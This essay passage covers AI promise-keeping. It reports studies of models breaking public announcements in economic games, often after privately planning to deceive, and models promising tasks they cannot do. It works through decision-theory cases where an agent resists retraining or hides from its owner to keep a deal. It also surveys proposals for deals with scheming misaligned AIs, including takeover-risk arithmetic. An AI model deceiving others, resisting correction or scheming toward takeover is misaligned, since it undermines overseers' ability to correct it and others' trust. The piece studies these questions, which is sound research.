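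In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models and six games. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill evenly. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Five diners get 3 each if all order the cheap dish and 2 each if all order the expensive one, but anyone who switches from cheap to expensive gains 3.8 at the others' expense. Each model read the rules, a statement of what it had "publicly announced", and the other players' announcements, then chose in private.

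The models broke their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, they broke them 72.9% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. In most cases where a model broke its promise, its written reasoning showed little or no recognition that it was doing so.

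These rates don't show that models will break promises this often in ordinary use. The experimenters chose the announcements themselves, told the models to maximise their payout, and set no penalty for breaking an announcement. A causal decision theorist with those instructions would always order the expensive dish.

A later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models write their own announcements. Groups of five models played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, acted, and then saw what everyone had done. The same model could be honest in one game but not in another.

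| Model, in a group of its own kind | Announcements broken in one game | Announcements broken in another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (the least effort sets everyone's reward) | 96.7% (splitting the bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (the least effort sets everyone's reward) | 61.9% (somebody has to volunteer) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (fishing in a shared lake) | 98.6% (going to a bar that may be crowded) |

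In the games with the highest rates, more than 90% of the broken announcements were already in the private plans: the model had written that it would say one thing and do another. (Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is also just text the model produces, and may not reveal what actually led to its choice.)

Keeping to an announcement is also different from cooperating. Five copies of Llama broke 98.4% of their announcements about dinner, but mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, so they earned 2.99 each. When Claude and GPT-5.2 dined together, both at first usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, but their earnings stayed at 2 each. A single Llama among four Claudes tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, and it earned 0.02 a round while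 the Claudes averaged 2.62.

AI models sometimes make promises that are empty from the start. In *Empty Commitments* (2026), Tang, Shen and colleagues gave models 293 requests, such as one for a reminder the next morning. When the models had no tools and no information about their own set-up, four small open models promised something impossible, or claimed to have done it already, in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. Telling the small models that they run only when the user writes to them nearly halved their failures. But even with a scheduling tool, every model sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. Anyone who can inspect a model's tools can detect an empty promise as soon as the model makes it.

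### Reliability and correctability

Developers need to be able to correct an AI agent if they find that it has the wrong goals. But an agent that never reconsiders a deal has a reason to resist any change that would stop it from keeping the deal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the stranded machine's developers will retrain it so that it doesn't pay, and the price is fixed at $1,000. The driver rescues the machine if it would resist the retraining and pay, but not if it would accept the retraining. Judged by its starting beliefs, an updateless machine therefore does $999,000 better if its policy is to resist. The same policy would also lead it to resist retraining that would stop it from keeping a foolish promise or carrying out a threat.

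An agent that reopens every deal doesn't have this reason to resist, but it has the lucky farmer's problem. Others can't count on it to keep a deal once doing so would leave it worse off.

A promise with a stated probability can also give an agent a reason to avoid correction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the robot's owner will call it away if its first try fails. Even if the robot always tries again when it can, the gate opens with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.868. If it has promised a probability of 0.9, it can keep its promise only by hiding from its owner, which raises the probability to 0.91.

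One remedy is a deal that lapses if a human instructs the agent to do something else. The robot could promise only that, if nobody called it away, its policy would open the gate with probability at least 0.9. That probability is 0.91 whether or not the robot hides, so hiding no longer helps it keep the promise. The person at the gate must then allow for the chance that the robot's owner will call it away, just as the driver must allow for retraining.

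Such a clause can also be abused. Durfee and Singh warn that an agent can attach so many conditions to a promise that it becomes worthless. An agent that wanted out of a deal might persuade its owner to cancel, and an owner might cancel simply because the agent had already received its benefit. The other side would be safer if an owner who cancelled had to pay compensation. The driver wouldn't mind the retraining if the developers then owed her the $1,000, and the machine could let them retrain it without losing the rescue. But this only works if a court or something else can make the developers pay and money is a good substitute for what the machine promised. A large bill might also make them hesitate to correct a dangerous machine.

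The agent also has to know who can release it from an agreement. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six models in a simulated office chat. A colleague asks the model to do something later, such as book a room once an agenda is final, and the model agrees. Somebody then cancels the request. Under the researchers' rule, only the person who received the promise, somebody that person names, or somebody authorised by the operator's policy can release the model.

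When it had no stated policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of cases where an unrelated colleague told it to. Qwen3.5-9B often made the opposite mistake. When the person who had asked for the booking cancelled it, the model acknowledged the cancellation but still carried out the original request in 69% of cases.

A paragraph explaining who could cancel promises almost completely stopped GPT-6.1 Sol from wrongly dropping them, but it didn't stop Qwen3.5-9B from carrying out cancelled ones. Keeping a written record of their promises prevented the second mistake in four of the five models tested. A deal that ends on instruction therefore seems to need both a clear rule and a reliable record. The rule must also let the developers cancel the deal, and the counterparty must know this beforehand.

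### Agreements between people and AI systems

Some researchers propose that developers also make deals with an AI itself, in case it is misaligned, meaning it has goals they didn't intend. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that hides such goals, has less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting power, and expects its developers to replace it with a more capable AI that may have different goals. The developers could offer to put money into a foundation whose trustees would spend it on the AI's behalf. In return, the AI would reveal that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security flaws it knew of. Both sides could gain, because both would lose if a later AI with different goals took over.

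In this deal, the developers are the hitchhiker, since they have what they wanted once the AI has confessed. The AI is the driver, and it is poorly placed to judge whether the developers will keep their side of the deal, since they control almost everything it sees. One reader of Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* (2025) objects that people could wipe the AI's memory and repeat the negotiation, and so get its information without giving anything in return. Finnveden answers that the AI doesn't need certainty, only a high enough probability that the developers will keep their side of the deal.

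He illustrates how expensive distrust could be. Suppose people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. There may be only a 50% chance that they will follow through, and the AI may halve that again because it can't be sure its evidence is genuine. The offer is then worth

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

of future resources to the AI, barely enough to dissuade it from a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. Finnveden is hesitant about paying so much. He is more optimistic when there are several AIs with different goals, because they would find it hard to trust one another too. In a rough calculation, he estimates that a company could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a hundredth of its present size if it promised 10% of its shares for such payments.

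Developers also constantly test AIs in invented situations, so a real offer may look like another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that developers never deceive an AI about deals, reserve a special string of text for statements they guarantee to be true, and compensate AIs for any harm they suffer by helping. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops these suggestions into rules a company could adopt. The company would remove the special text from users' messages so that outsiders couldn't misuse it, and an officer would report on compliance every quarter. The company would also keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of every model it deployed, so that it could compensate the model later.

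This would limit some useful experiments, since researchers learn a lot from seeing what an AI does when it wrongly believes a situation is real. It also wouldn't solve the problem of enforcement. A reader of *Being honest with AIs* says he wouldn't lend a million dollars on good faith even to people he considers honest. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours quick payments that the AI can check and the developers can't take back. It adds that one company has no authority to promise away the resources of future generations.

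The developers also have reasons to distrust the AI. Its goals may drift, or copies working elsewhere may not act as if they had agreed to anything. How much this matters depends on what the developers want from the deal. A single copy can provide evidence of misalignment in one conversation, and the developers can often check it immediately. But a promise never to seize power has to bind almost every copy for a long time, and the developers may be unable to tell whether the AI is keeping it. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes deals with a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, in which people pay later if they can verify that the AI complied.

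Retraining could help such a deal or undermine it. "Making deals with early schemers" suggests training the AI on documents about the agreement, so that its other copies know about it. But if the AI confesses to scheming, the developers have a reason to retrain or withdraw it. The law professor Peter Salib, quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, thinks the deal could therefore be bad for the AI even if the developers keep their word, because it would lose the chance to contribute to the future. Keeping the old weights would let the developers pay the version that agreed, but wouldn't necessarily return it to work. Payment could also encourage scheming. Transformer notes that if developers paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme to have evidence to sell.

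According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic tried such a deal with the model Claude 3 Opus. They gave it a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, instead of deceiving them. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted the offer more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.
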